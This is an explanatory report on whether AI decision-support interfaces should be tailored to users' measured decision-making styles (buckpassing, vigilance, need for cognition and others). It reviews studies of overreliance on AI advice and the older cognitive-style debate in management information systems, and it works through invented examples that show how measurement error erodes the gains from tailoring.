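# Tailoring AI Decision Support to Users' Decision-Making Styles

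## What decision-making styles are and how AI decision support works

AI decision support is software that advises a person who still makes the final choice. A doctor may use it to check a diagnosis, or a borrower to compare loans. Users differ in how they usually decide. Some gather information at length, some act on a first impression, and some would rather let another person choose. Psychologists call such a habit a decision-making style and usually measure it with a questionnaire. Tailoring means giving users different forms of support based on measured differences between them, and style is one difference that designers could use.

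*Passing the Buck to AI* (Mei, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 810 volunteers sorted nutrition statements into facts and myths for an imagined pamphlet on children's health. Participants could answer unaided, open a verdict from the chatbot ChatGPT, or open the verdict and then its explanation. One statement was that pregnant women should eat for two. This is a myth, but the AI verdict was "fact". Two participants who opened that verdict might respond differently. One might find it odd, read the explanation, compare it with what she already knows and answer "myth". The other might be glad to have an answer and move on. Both would have seen the same screen and read the same warning that the AI might be wrong. The question for tailored decision support is whether they should have seen different screens.

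People can read the AI's explanation and still answer wrongly. The AI's verdict was wrong on nine of the study's 30 statements. Three of these errors were ChatGPT's own. The researchers created the other six by reversing correct verdicts and having ChatGPT argue for the reversed ones. When the verdict was wrong, participants answered correctly 23% of the time if they had looked at it and 57% of the time if they had not. When it was right, they answered correctly 90% of the time if they had looked and 84% if they had not. Part of the gap on wrong verdicts may exist because people probably ask for help on the statements they find hardest.

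### The forms that AI support takes

The advice comes from a model that has learned patterns from earlier data. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, a study of disease screening, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) trained models on symptom data. Their tool took a fictitious patient's symptoms and returned one of three diseases: common cold, influenza or dengue fever. A language model such as ChatGPT can also write out its reasons. With either kind of model, the same prediction can reach the user in several forms.

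The simplest form of AI decision support is a recommendation alone, such as a screen that shows only "influenza". A recommendation with explanation also gives reasons, such as the symptoms that weighed most. An explanation-only system shows which symptoms point towards or away from each disease and leaves the diagnosis to the user. With help on request, the system gives advice only when the user asks for it. In the last common form, users enter their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and can then keep or change theirs.

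Designers can combine these approaches. Mei and colleagues offered help on request in two layers, first the verdict and then the explanation. On average, participants opened the verdict for only 30% of statements and the explanation for 23%. Von Felten and colleagues had their 46 participants answer first, which is also the usual arrangement in research on appropriate reliance. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used a step-by-step procedure of this kind and four showed the advice at once (some did both).

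Cognitive forcing is researchers' term for interface steps that make the user think before accepting advice. These steps include giving the AI's help only on request, having the user answer first, and making the user wait for the AI's answer.

### Relying too much and too little

Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is observable behaviour. Raees and Papangelis distinguish between them because they don't always match. For example, a person may have little trust in a system but still have to use it. Overreliance is following AI advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance is following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice.

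A researcher can apply these definitions strictly only by knowing what the user thought before seeing the advice. Von Felten and colleagues use a scheme that compares the user's first answer, the AI's advice and the user's final answer.

| User's first answer | AI advice | User keeps the first answer | User switches to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Appropriate reliance (on oneself) | Overreliance |
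| Wrong | Right | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance (on the AI) |
| Right | Right | Reliance is not visible | No switch to make |
| Wrong | Wrong, with the same answer | Reliance is not visible | No switch to make |

When a user already agrees with the AI, the final answer doesn't show whether the advice had any effect. In the food-myth experiment, participants gave the same answer as the AI on about 83% of the statements where they had opened its verdict, but also on 67% of those where they had not. Agreement alone is therefore a poor measure of reliance, although many studies use it.

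The first two rows of the table yield two ratios. Relative self-reliance takes the cases in which the user began right and the AI was wrong, and gives the share in which the user held firm. Relative AI reliance takes the cases in which the user began wrong and the AI was right, and gives the share in which the user switched:

- relative self-reliance = kept right answers ÷ (kept right answers + overreliance)
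- relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ (switches to right advice + underreliance)

The ideal score is 1 on both ratios. Suppose a user starts out right on 10 cases where the AI is wrong and keeps 7 of those answers, and starts out wrong on 20 cases where the AI is right and corrects 18. That user scores 0.7 and 0.9. Someone who accepts all the AI's advice scores 0 and 1, and someone who ignores it scores 1 and 0. A design change that only makes people more suspicious of the AI will tend to raise the first ratio and lower the second, so designers need both ratios, and a study that reports only a fall in overreliance leaves out the second.

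### How psychologists measure style

*Cognitive Styles in Business and Management* (Armstrong and Cools, 2009) describes a burst of research on styles between the 1940s and the 1970s that produced many theories and instruments with overlapping definitions. Cognitive scientists then lost interest, just as management researchers took up the subject. *Decision Style Measures*, a catalogue from the University of British Columbia's Sauder School of Business, lists more than twenty instruments, five of which matter most here.

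| Instrument | Scale | What a high score indicates | Sample item, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Decision-Making Style inventory | Rational | Thorough search and logical evaluation | Decides in an orderly, logical way |
| | Intuitive | Reliance on hunches and feelings | Tends to go by intuition |
| | Dependent | Search for advice and direction from others | Seldom settles anything important without asking someone |
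| | Avoidant | Postponing and avoiding decisions | Leaves important decisions until the pressure mounts |
| | Spontaneous | A wish to be done with deciding | Usually decides in a snap |
| Melbourne Decision Making Questionnaire | Vigilance | Thorough search for and weighing of information | Looks for the drawbacks of every option |
| | Hypervigilance | Rushed and anxious deciding | Cannot think clearly when hurried |
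| | Buckpassing | Leaving decisions to someone else | Lets the other person decide if either could |
| | Procrastination | Putting decisions off | Delays acting even after deciding |
| Need for Cognition scale | One score | Seeking out and enjoying effortful thinking | Likes complex problems better than simple ones |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | Number correct, 0 to 3 | Overriding a tempting wrong answer | Works out the price of a ball from two facts about a bat and a ball |
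| Maximization Scale | One score | Seeking the best option, where others accept a good one | Refuses to settle for second best |

Scott and Bruce published the General Decision-Making Style inventory in 1995. It has 25 statements, five for each style, and respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. Scott and Bruce set out to measure four styles, but the spontaneous style emerged while they were developing the scales, so the set of five partly reflects how people answered the questions.

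The Melbourne questionnaire is based on the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann's theory that hard decisions are stressful and that people cope with the stress in four typical ways. According to the theory, everyone can use all four but relies on one more than the others. *Decision-Making Styles, Prosociality, and Behavioral Difficulties in Adolescent Offenders* describes the full version as having 22 items, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points. Mei and colleagues used 17 of them, leaving out procrastination because testing it would have meant giving participants potentially unlimited time.

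Researchers have studied Need for Cognition (NFC) more than any other trait in AI-assisted decisions. UBC Sauder's *Need for Cognition* defines it as a tendency to engage in and enjoy effortful thinking. The short form of the NFC scale has 18 items. The trait concerns motivation, so someone who scores low and doesn't enjoy puzzles can still read a mortgage contract line by line.

The Cognitive Reflection Test, which Frederick (2005) introduced in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, uses three short problems instead of a questionnaire. Each problem has an obvious answer that is wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. Among 3,428 respondents, most of them undergraduates, 33% solved none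 of the problems and 17% solved all three. Frederick called the test a measure of one type of cognitive ability. Psychologists still disagree about how much it reflects skill with numbers and how much it reflects a readiness to check one's first thought.

Maximizers search for the best option, while satisficers stop at the first that meets their standards. The economist Herbert Simon drew the distinction in the 1950s to describe how all people choose, arguing that nobody can maximize. Psychologists later used it to describe differences between people. Cheek and Schwartz (2016), in *On the meaning and measurement of maximization*, count 11 published measures and find that they are based on different definitions of maximizing. Some include difficulty in deciding, whereas others include only high standards, so the same person may be classified as a maximizer in one study but not in another.

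### Which scales fit the everyday labels

A designer who wants to tailor an interface will probably start from everyday descriptions of people as deliberate, intuitive, quick or cautious. The scales that measure decision-making style match some of these descriptions better than others.

The "deliberate" style matches existing scales best. The rational scale of the General Decision-Making Style inventory and the vigilance scale of the Melbourne questionnaire both measure careful search and comparison. Need for cognition (NFC) is related, but enjoying thinking is different from deciding carefully.

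The inventory's intuitive scale comes closest to measuring what "intuitive" means. A low score on the Cognitive Reflection Test is a poor substitute, because errors on three arithmetic puzzles are weak evidence of whether someone trusts hunches when choosing a house or a colleague.

"Quick" corresponds to the spontaneous scale. Hypervigilant people also hurry, but out of anxiety, and a screen that suits a calm, quick user may not suit an anxious one. The label also overlaps with the intuitive style in a newer instrument, UBC Sauder's *Decision Styles Scale (DSS)*, which defines that style as both fast and driven by hunches. However, the scale's five intuitive items cover gut feelings, hunches and first impressions, and none directly measures how long the person takes.

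No scale measures "cautious", and the word has several meanings, so a team that designs for "cautious users" hasn't specified which users it means. The word can mean thorough, which is vigilance, or slow to commit, which is closer to the avoidant style and procrastination. It can also mean unwilling to take risks, which psychologists measure with separate instruments. When people use an AI system, it may instead mean reluctant to believe the system's output, which none of the five instruments measures.

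### Style, ability, expertise, mood and personality

A person's decision-making style is only loosely related to how well they decide. UBC Sauder's *General Decision Making Style (GDMS)* lists correlations between the five styles and a test of decision-making competence: 0.22 for the rational style, −0.21 for the avoidant and −0.29 for the spontaneous, with no reliable link for the dependent and intuitive styles. Even the strongest of these correlations means that style and competence share only about 8% of their variation. Many quick deciders decide well, so an interface that treats spontaneous users as incompetent will often misclassify them.

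Expertise is specific to a field. An accountant may study every line of a tax return but leave the choice of tyres to the garage. For this reason, Mei and colleagues asked about nutrition knowledge separately from decision-making style. People who rated their knowledge highly did tend to score lower on buckpassing, but the correlation was weak (−0.20).

Personality is broader than style. It covers lasting traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness, that affect much more than decisions. Mood is more temporary than style. The Melbourne scales fall somewhere between trait and state. Appelt, Milch and colleagues (2011), in *The Decision Making Individual Differences Inventory*, classify them as measures of "decision approach", meaning how people manage a decision before and after making it, and reserve "style" for instruments such as Scott and Bruce's. Mei and colleagues also regard the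 four Melbourne patterns as ways of coping with stress that the situation can alter. If so, a buckpassing score from a questionnaire may poorly describe how someone decides when calm. This report counts the patterns as styles because the questions ask what people habitually do, but the patterns may be less fixed than the word "style" suggests.

### From scores to archetypes

All these instruments produce scores, and most people fall somewhere in the middle. Researchers or designers group people with similar scores or behaviour into archetypes, which are named types of user, such as the cautious or the intuitive decision-maker. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) uses the word differently, for 17 recurring ways of dividing roles between a person and a language model. Those archetypes don't indicate the user's decision-making style.

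Sorting people into types by their scores requires choosing cutoffs. Frederick compared respondents who solved none of his three problems with those who solved all three, which left half the sample out of most comparisons. Mei and colleagues used the full range of scores in their main analyses, but for their charts they called a buckpassing score "high" if it was more than one standard deviation (a measure of spread) above the average. With an average of 4.56 out of 12 and a standard deviation of 3.03, the high group begins at 8. A person with 7 points counts as average but could have joined the high group by changing one answer from "not true for me" to "sometimes true for me". Measurement error makes the classification of people near the cutoff even less certain.

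A person can also fit more than one type. In the same sample, the correlation between vigilance and buckpassing was close to zero (−0.05), so some people report both that they weigh every option and that they like others to choose. Labelling each person by their highest raw score would not separate people into types, because the average vigilance score was 9.41 out of 12 and nearly everyone would be labelled vigilant.

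The label also depends on the comparison group. Among participants under 18, who scored higher on buckpassing, the same one-standard-deviation rule would put the cutoff between 8 and 9. Among those aged 45 to 54, it would be between 5 and 6. A score of 7 is therefore ordinary in the younger group and high in the older one, and a system that chose its screen by archetype would show different screens to two people who gave identical answers.

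## The case for tailoring to style

Researchers proposed fitting computer output to the user's style about fifty years before chatbots gave everyday advice. In the 1970s, firms were installing management information systems, which turned company data into reports for managers. Management scientists wanted managers to act on such reports and suspected that differences in cognitive style made this less likely. Cognitive style, an older and broader term than decision-making style, means a person's habitual way of taking in and using information. *The Effectiveness of the Cognitive-Style Constraint in Implementing Operations Research Proposals* (Huysmans, 1970) described a laboratory experiment on whether a difference in style between analyst and manager affected the manager's use of the analyst's recommendations. *Cognitive Style and the Acceptance of Management Science Recommendations* (Doktor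 and Hamilton, 1973) also studied the style of the written report, in identical trials with graduate students and practising managers.

Mason and Mitroff (1973), in *A Program for Research on Management Information Systems*, defined an information system as including at least a person of a certain psychological type, who needs evidence to solve a problem within an organisation, and a mode of presenting that evidence. They argued that most earlier research had assumed one psychological type, one class of problem, one or two ways of producing evidence and one mode of presentation. By their definition, a system that produces accurate reports can still be badly designed if those reports don't suit their reader.

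According to Burton Swanson's (1984) *Comments on "The Invasion of the Mind" by I.I. Mitroff*, Mason and Mitroff also speculated that designers might miss this because they tend to be "thinking-sensation" types, who reason impersonally from concrete facts, and wrongly assume managers are the same. Later work proposed a story-telling information system to appeal to the "feeling side" of management.

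Bariff and Lusk (1977) made the most practical proposal, in *Cognitive and Personality Tests for the Design of Management Information Systems*. Firms that wanted users to accept a change to their information system relied on observation and interviews. Bariff and Lusk suggested measuring users' cognitive style and their "implementation apprehension", which covered resistance to change, defence mechanisms and tolerance of stress. They included both measures in a field study. The second measure accounts for managers who can understand a new report but don't want it.

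Benbasat and Taylor (1978) took up the same question in *The Impact of Cognitive Styles on Information System Design*. In *A Critique of Cognitive Styles Theory and Research*, Taylor and Benbasat (1980) faulted the field's theory, tests and study designs. Huber (1983), in *Cognitive Style as a Basis for MIS and DSS Designs*, concluded that research on cognitive style was unlikely ever to yield usable design guidelines.

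Two changes since then have strengthened the case for tailoring. A language model can turn the same figures into a table, a paragraph or a story in seconds, so extra versions take little work. A poor fit may also do more harm, because people using an AI adviser that doesn't suit them may accept a wrong answer from it, while a manager who disliked a printed report could ignore it.

### Executives who received identical advice

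The best-known modern version of the argument concerns company leaders. *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making* (Meissner and Keding, 2021), an article in the business magazine MIT Sloan Management Review, reports a study of 140 senior executives in the United States. The researchers asked them all to consider the same investment in a new technology that could open up new business, and told them that an AI system for evaluating business opportunities had recommended it. The executives then said how likely they were to invest, how much money they would commit and what input they would want from an AI.

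Some executives invested up to 18% more than others on the same advice, depending on their decision-making style. Meissner and Keding used four styles, close to those of the General Decision-Making Style inventory but with the intuitive and spontaneous styles combined. Rational executives seemed reluctant to give up autonomy, while avoidant ones were happy to let the AI decide. The researchers derived three archetypes from these differences.

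Skeptics don't follow the AI's recommendation. They are analytical, want to understand the details before they commit, and distrust a system whose workings they can't see. Their typical error is an illusion of control, in which they overrate their own judgment and underrate the AI's. Delegators largely hand the decision to the AI because they then feel less personal risk. This can speed up a decision or break a deadlock, but a delegator may also treat the AI as insurance against blame and take risks that the company shouldn't take. Interactors treat the AI as one tool among several and are willing to act on its analysis. Meissner and Keding name no typical error for them.

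The article's remedies differ by archetype, but none involves screen design. It recommends that companies give skeptics a better explanation of the AI's benefits and of the data and parameters behind its suggestion, and stress to delegators that the executive keeps final authority. It also recommends that executives learn their own tendencies, that a colleague who isn't involved in the decision point out problems, and that teams mix the archetypes so that their tendencies balance.

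The study supports the claim that people respond differently to the same advice, but it can't show who responded well. Investing in an unproven technology has no known right answer, so nobody can say whether the skeptics relied on the AI too little or the delegators too much. Since every executive heard that the AI favoured investing, the 18% may also partly reflect a general appetite for investment. In the press release from MIT Sloan Management Review (2021), Keding describes the same behavioural patterns as relevant "whether or not AI is involved", which is consistent with this. The executives may have treated the AI as they treat any adviser. That would still matter to a designer, but the problem would be older and more general than reliance on AI.

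### Recommendations for buckpassers

In Mei and colleagues' food-myth experiment, people who scored higher on buckpassing opened the AI's verdict more often and spent less time on its explanations, while more vigilant people spent longer on them. The researchers base three recommendations for interface design on these findings.

Cognitive forcing steps, such as having users answer before they see the AI's advice, reduce overreliance in general. But buckpassers tend to hand decisions over because deciding is stressful, and a demanding step could add to the stress. Mei and colleagues therefore suggest low-effort steps for them, combined with a nudge such as a reminder of what could go wrong if they rely on the AI too much.

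The researchers also suggest making explanations easier to absorb. Their experiment used text explanations, and they thought the length might have discouraged buckpassers. They cite research on learning in which people found material less taxing when they could both see and hear it. They also suggest leaving out what a user already knows, which means adjusting for expertise as well as style.

The last recommendation is to let users set the length and detail of explanations themselves. A vigilant user could ask for references and worked examples, and a buckpasser for a short version. This avoids classifying users, but it assumes that they will choose what is good for them. A buckpasser may pick the shortest explanation because it makes it easier to avoid thinking about the decision.

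All participants used the same interface, so the experiment provides evidence that users differ but did not test whether any of these designs helps them. Performance did not differ significantly between the styles. The researchers' case is that a small difference in how readily people consult an unreliable AI could add up over many decisions.

### The right help for the person and the moment

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) make a broader version of the proposal in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Most systems give everyone a recommendation and an explanation for every case, and earlier studies found that this format leads people to accept wrong advice. Alternatives, such as giving an explanation without a recommendation, have their own drawbacks. Buçinca and colleagues argue that no single format is likely to be best everywhere,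 because the best choice depends on how certain the AI is, what the designer wants to achieve and who the user is. In a news article from Harvard's engineering school, Buçinca says the aim is AI that "accounts for and optimizes for how the human processes its advice".

They express this as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choosing actions one after another. The state, *s*, is what the system knows at a given moment, including the AI's certainty, an estimate of the user's knowledge and the user's Need for Cognition (NFC). The action, *a*, is the kind of help, such as no help, an explanation alone or help on request. The reward is whatever the designer wants more of, for instance correct decisions or learning. From records of earlier users, the system estimates *Q(s, a)*, the total reward it can expect after giving help *a* in state *s* and choosing well from then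 on. It then follows a simple rule:

π(*s*) = the action *a* with the highest *Q(s, a)*

When the AI is uncertain about a case, the rule might withhold the AI's recommendation from one user and show another only the explanation. When the AI is confident about the next case, both users might get a full recommendation. The choice depends on the case as well as the user's NFC, which makes the proposal more flexible than a fixed screen for each archetype. In two experiments, support chosen this way produced more accurate decisions than fixed designs, but because the method also responded to the case, the gain isn't evidence for tailoring to NFC alone.

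One of their observations shows why the choice of trait matters. People low in NFC rarely asked for help when it was available on request, while those high in NFC were more than twice as eager to see it. In Mei and colleagues' experiment, buckpassers asked more often than others. Help on request would therefore give low-NFC users too little advice and do little to restrain buckpassers, even though a designer might think of both groups as people who avoid mental effort.

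Other researchers now make similar recommendations. Cau and Spano (2026), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, call for explanations tailored to users' personality, cognitive characteristics and task. *Beyond Awareness* (2025), which is about self-confidence calibration (whether people are as sure as they should be), recommends support that takes account of NFC and actively open-minded thinking, the readiness to look for evidence against one's own view.

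### The argument, premise by premise

These proposals share an argument with four premises. All four are empirical, which means that evidence could show any of them to be false.

| Step | Kind of claim | Section with the main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People differ in decision-making style, and the differences last | Empirical | The case against tailoring to style |
| Style changes how people use AI advice | Empirical | Do decision-making styles predict how people use AI advice? |
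| A design that helps people of one style fails people of another | Empirical | Does tailored support lead to better decisions? |
| A system can identify a user's style accurately enough | Empirical | The case against tailoring to style; Two alternatives |
| Therefore, design should depend on style | Partly a value judgment | Should support match a user's style or offset it? |

Some proposals depend more than others on lasting differences between users. Meissner and Keding hold that styles produce consistent responses across tasks and situations. In an earlier version of their paper, *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca and colleagues call NFC a stable personality trait. Mei and colleagues assume less stability, since they think buckpassing varies with the situation. They see this variation as useful to designers,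 who could adapt support to a person's current state.

Style could also affect how people use AI advice in ways that their behaviour alone doesn't reveal. In *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026), people with a more rational style consulted a conversational assistant called SERA slightly more often (a correlation of 0.20), and so did people with a more avoidant style (0.21). Each correlation accounts for only about 4% of the variation in use, but together they provide one of the better arguments for tailoring. A rational user may consult the assistant to compare the options, and an avoidant user may do so because the choice feels too uncertain. A system could tell these users apart by measuring their style, but not by counting their requests alone.

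The most demanding premise is that a design which helps one style fails another. It requires a crossover interaction, in which different designs are best for different groups, rather than just any difference between users. Suppose half of a system's users are vigilant and half are buckpassers, and a designer tests a detailed screen and a brief one. The following accuracy figures are invented.

| | Detailed screen | Brief screen |
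|---|---|---|
| Vigilant users | 80% | 75% |
| Buckpassers | 60% | 70% |
| Everyone | 70% | 72.5% |

Giving each group its better screen yields 75%, 2.5 percentage points more than the best single design. If vigilant users instead scored 82% with the brief screen and the other scores stayed the same, they would still do better than buckpassers, but the brief screen would be best for everyone and tailoring would gain nothing.

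Some of the evidence that supporters cite shows only that a kind of support helps one group more than another. Buçinca and colleagues, for example, note that people high in need for cognition (NFC) benefit more than others from cognitive forcing. If people low in NFC also benefit, only less, the finding is a reason to give everyone cognitive forcing. *Engaging with AI* (2025) comes closer to supporting tailoring to style. It compared six kinds of support for decisions about managing diabetes and found that none served both fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. However, the same patient may use both ways of thinking on the same day, and the paper's call for adaptive support mentions task complexity, expertise and how often people decide, not style.

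The invented figures also show how accurately the system must identify users. Each vigilant user mistakenly given the brief screen loses 5 points, and each buckpasser mistakenly given the detailed one loses 10. If the system misclassifies the same share of both groups, the average loss is 7.5 points times that share, so the gain of 2.5 points disappears once it misclassifies one user in three. If the crossover were smaller, a lower error rate would cancel the gain.

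Questionnaires are the usual way to identify style, but a system can also look for patterns in what a person writes. *Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversational agent for people facing major life decisions. Users first write down their thoughts alone. A language model then sorts these into internal thoughts (feelings and values), external ones (facts, constraints and other people) and experiential ones (lessons from the past), with a further category for anything else. Each thought scores one point, plus one for every detail that elaborates on it. Someone weighing a job in another city might write three external thoughts with two details each, one internal thought with no details, and nothing about past moves. These categories would score 9, 1 and 0. When the agent tries to broaden the person's thinking, it asks about the neglected category,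 which in this example is past experience. At other times it asks the person to develop a thought that has little detail.

The researchers compared this agent with one that had the same goals and language model but kept no profile of the user. Among 128 participants, those who used the profiling agent combined more kinds of thinking in their writing and rated its support for all-round reflection more highly. The agent without a profile drew nearly everyone towards analytical language. This is good evidence that a system can respond to individual patterns of thought and that people notice. The study can't show whether profiling improves decisions, because participants didn't make any. The profiling agent also tracked how a person was thinking about one problem, which may differ from that person's habitual style.

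Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion still depends on the value judgments that the gain in accuracy justifies testing users and keeping psychological data about them, and that it is fair to show two people different screens for the same decision.

### One loan and four screens

Suppose a borrower needs $10,000 for a new roof and has two offers. Loan A runs for five years at 9% and costs about $208 a month. Loan B runs for three years at 8% and costs about $313 a month. Loan A costs nearly $1,200 more in total. The borrower can afford either payment and wants to pay as little as possible overall, so Loan B is the right choice. An AI adviser usually recommends Loan B in such cases, but it sometimes gives too much weight to the monthly payment and recommends Loan A.

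A designer who accepted the argument for tailoring might build these four screens.

| User | Screen | Error to prevent | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | The recommendation, a full comparison of costs, and the data and assumptions behind the advice | Rejecting B when the AI rightly recommends it | Proposed: adapted from Meissner and Keding's remedy for skeptics |
| Intuitive | The recommendation beside two similar past borrowers, with what the AI predicted for each and what happened | Dropping a correct first impression of B because the AI recommends A | Tested on users in general, not by style |
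| Quick | Both total costs in one line, a request to choose before the advice appears, and a short wait before the "accept" button works | Accepting A before noticing the extra $1,200 | Tested on users in general, not by style |
| Buckpasser | One easy question about the budget, a two-sentence explanation in text and audio, and a reminder of who must repay the loan | Letting the AI choose A without checking its reasons | Proposed: adapted from Mei and colleagues |

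The cautious user's screen suits a borrower who distrusts the AI and wants to check its reasoning. A borrower who tends to put decisions off could spend weeks studying the comparison while the roof leaks. That borrower might do better with a short list and a deadline.

The intuitive user's screen draws on *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen and colleagues, 2023), which compared two kinds of explanation. One listed the features that had influenced the AI's prediction, and the other showed two similar examples. The examples disturbed people's intuitions less, and they were a strong warning when the AI had been wrong about both. Our borrower might feel that B is better because it ends sooner, see that the AI misjudged two similar people, and keep to B. Mei and colleagues recommend such examples for people who rely on intuition, but Chen and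 colleagues did not compare intuitive people with others, so examples may be better for everyone on such tasks.

The evidence is most direct for the quick user, since earlier experiments found that cognitive forcing reduces overreliance. It is unknown whether it works as well for people who score high on the spontaneous scale. It may not, because people high in NFC benefit more, and the extra steps could therefore help least when a quick user also dislikes effortful thinking. Such a user might pick a loan at random to get past the first question.

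The buckpasser may press "accept" just as fast, but for a different reason, so the designer asks less of them. "Could you pay $313 a month and still cover your other bills?" takes little effort to answer, and a "yes" removes the main argument for Loan A. The reminder about repayment serves the same purpose as Meissner and Keding's advice to tell delegators that the final authority is theirs. But the reminder could also backfire. If stress makes people hand decisions over, reminding them that the debt will be theirs may make them more eager to let the AI decide.

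## The case against tailoring to style

By the early 1980s, researchers had spent more than a decade trying to fit computer reports to managers' cognitive styles, and George Huber doubted that they should continue. His 1983 article in *Management Science*, "Cognitive Style as a Basis for MIS and DSS Designs: Much Ado About Nothing?", covers management information systems (MIS) and decision support systems (DSS), programs that helped managers compare options.

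Huber concluded that existing research on cognitive style gave designers no satisfactory basis for working rules, such as which report to build for which manager. He also concluded that further research was unlikely to produce such rules. This second conclusion is bolder, since better studies can replace weak ones. Three years earlier, Taylor and Benbasat had suggested ways to correct the field's weaknesses, including its many poorly validated tests.

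One dispute over such a test concerned the Minnesota experiments, a series of studies of management information systems. Zmud argued that the experiments' style test missed part of the difference between analytic thinkers, who work through a problem step by step, and heuristic thinkers, who rely more on rules of thumb. The reply, *On the Validity of the Analytic-Heuristic Instrument Utilized in "The Minnesota Experiments"* (1978), acknowledged that Zmud had raised important questions.

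Huber advised managers to keep a "healthy skepticism" toward proposals to design a system around paper-and-pencil tests of its users' style, such as Bariff and Lusk's in 1977. He asked researchers interested in system design whether studying cognitive style was a wise use of their resources.

### Five reports and 403 readers

A 1979 experiment shows why designers found so little to use. *The Effect of Cognitive Style and Report Format on Task Performance* classified 403 people as high or low analytic by their scores on the Embedded Figures Test, which involves finding a simple shape hidden in a complicated drawing. Participants then ranked five reports based on the same data by how difficult they expected each to be, and answered 20 questions using one.

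Both groups expected the raw data to be easiest, followed by a table of percentages, a histogram, a cumulative graph of the raw data and a cumulative graph of the percentages. (A cumulative graph shows how many cases fall at or below each value.) The high-analytic group did better with all five reports, and both groups did worse with the reports they had expected to be harder. Both did best with the raw data, so these results don't support giving tables to one group and graphs to the other.

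The paper found that cognitive style was related to performance but was not useful for choosing a report format. For similar tasks, it therefore suggests assigning the work to high-analytic people and choosing the report that users consider least complex, which leads to the same report for everyone.

The experiment used only one task, so another task might have produced a different result. The Embedded Figures Test has right and wrong answers, unlike a questionnaire about whether someone trusts hunches. The label "high analytic" may therefore partly reflect ability, and more able people would probably do better with any report.

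### Robey's reply and a later attempt at revival

Robey (1983), in *Cognitive Style and DSS Design*, agreed that Huber's conclusions appeared justified, but thought that awareness of cognitive style could be valuable while a system is being developed. For example, a designer who prefers tables could remember that the client may not, and ask what they prefer. This doesn't require a rule for designing screens from test scores, so Huber's objection doesn't apply.

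A year earlier, Robey and Taggart (1982), in *Human Information Processing in Information and Decision Support Systems*, had recommended designing systems for the type of thinking that the task requires. They described a logical left brain hemisphere and an intuitive right one, a framing that is now dated. They argued that a system for complex tasks should support intuition as well as logic. Such a system could be the same for every user.

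*Research issues of internet-integrated cognitive style* (2012) reports that cognitive style later lost researchers' attention because it had produced few usable results. The paper argues for reviving the subject, partly because decision-making had become more integrated with technology, particularly the internet. That integration is a good reason to care about how well systems suit their users, but it doesn't show that users with different styles need different designs. Similar doubts have arisen in AI research, where Nimmo and colleagues asked whether personalising explanations is a "rabbit hole".

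### When a second design is worth building

A second design improves accuracy only if there is a crossover interaction, as the example of vigilant users and buckpassers showed. The gain then depends on how large each group is and how much it has at stake.

Suppose a questionnaire divides users into two equal groups, which the designer calls cautious and intuitive. Both groups face the same decisions, using either design A or design B. The accuracy figures below are invented.

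| | Design A | Design B | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious users | 78% | 74% | A, by 4 points |
| Intuitive users | 70% | 76% | B, by 6 points |
| Everyone | 74% | 75% | B, by 1 point |

If the designer can build only one version, it should be B, which has an average accuracy of 75%. Giving each group its better design yields accuracies of 78% and 76%, which average 77%, so tailoring gains 2 percentage points. The whole gain comes from the cautious users, who make up half of all users and gain 4 points each. The intuitive users would have had B anyway.

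The same reasoning works for groups of any size. Let *p* be the share of cautious users, *a* their advantage from design A, and *b* the intuitive users' advantage from design B. Then:

gain from tailoring = the smaller of *p* × *a* and (1 − *p*) × *b*

In the example, these amounts are 0.5 × 4 = 2 and 0.5 × 6 = 3, so the gain is 2 points. If only one user in ten were cautious, the gain would fall to 0.4 points, even though each cautious user would benefit as much as before.

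If intuitive users instead scored 72% with design A and 70% with design B, the crossover would disappear. Cautious users would benefit twice as much from A as intuitive users would, but A would be best for both groups. Giving everyone A would produce an average of 75%, and tailoring would add nothing.

### How measurement error reduces the gain

The gain of 2 points assumes that the system knows which users are cautious, but a questionnaire can only estimate this. A questionnaire's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. The rest is noise, such as misread questions. Suppose the reliability is 0.74, which is respectable for a short scale.

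The correlation between people's measured scores and their true scores is the square root of the reliability, or about 0.86.

The designer then splits the users at the median, calling the upper half intuitive and the lower half cautious. A user is on the correct side if the measured and true scores are both in the upper half or both in the lower half. If the scores are normally distributed, a standard formula gives the share of users for whom this is true:

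share on the correct side = 1/2 + arcsin(√0.74) / π ≈ 0.5 + 1.036 / 3.142 ≈ 0.83

The arcsine is the angle, in radians, whose sine is the number in brackets. The formula gives one half when reliability is 0, which is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 when reliability is 1, which means everyone is on the correct side.

The remaining 17% of users get the wrong design. Cautious users lose 4 points as a result and intuitive users lose 6, or 5 on average. Across all users the loss is 0.17 × 5 = 0.85 points, so an ordinary amount of measurement error reduces the gain from 2 points to about 1.15, a drop of more than 40%.

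Sorting errors do the most damage when one group gains much more from its matching design than the other. Suppose cautious users were only 1 point more accurate with design A, while intuitive users were 9 points more accurate with design B. Perfect sorting would gain half a point over giving everyone B. Misassigning 17% of users would lose 0.85 points, so the tailored system would be less accurate than the single design.

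The calculation may overstate the loss, because it treats everyone in a group as benefiting equally from the right design. Most misassigned users have true scores near the median. If the advantage of one design over the other grows gradually with the score, these users lose little by getting the wrong one.

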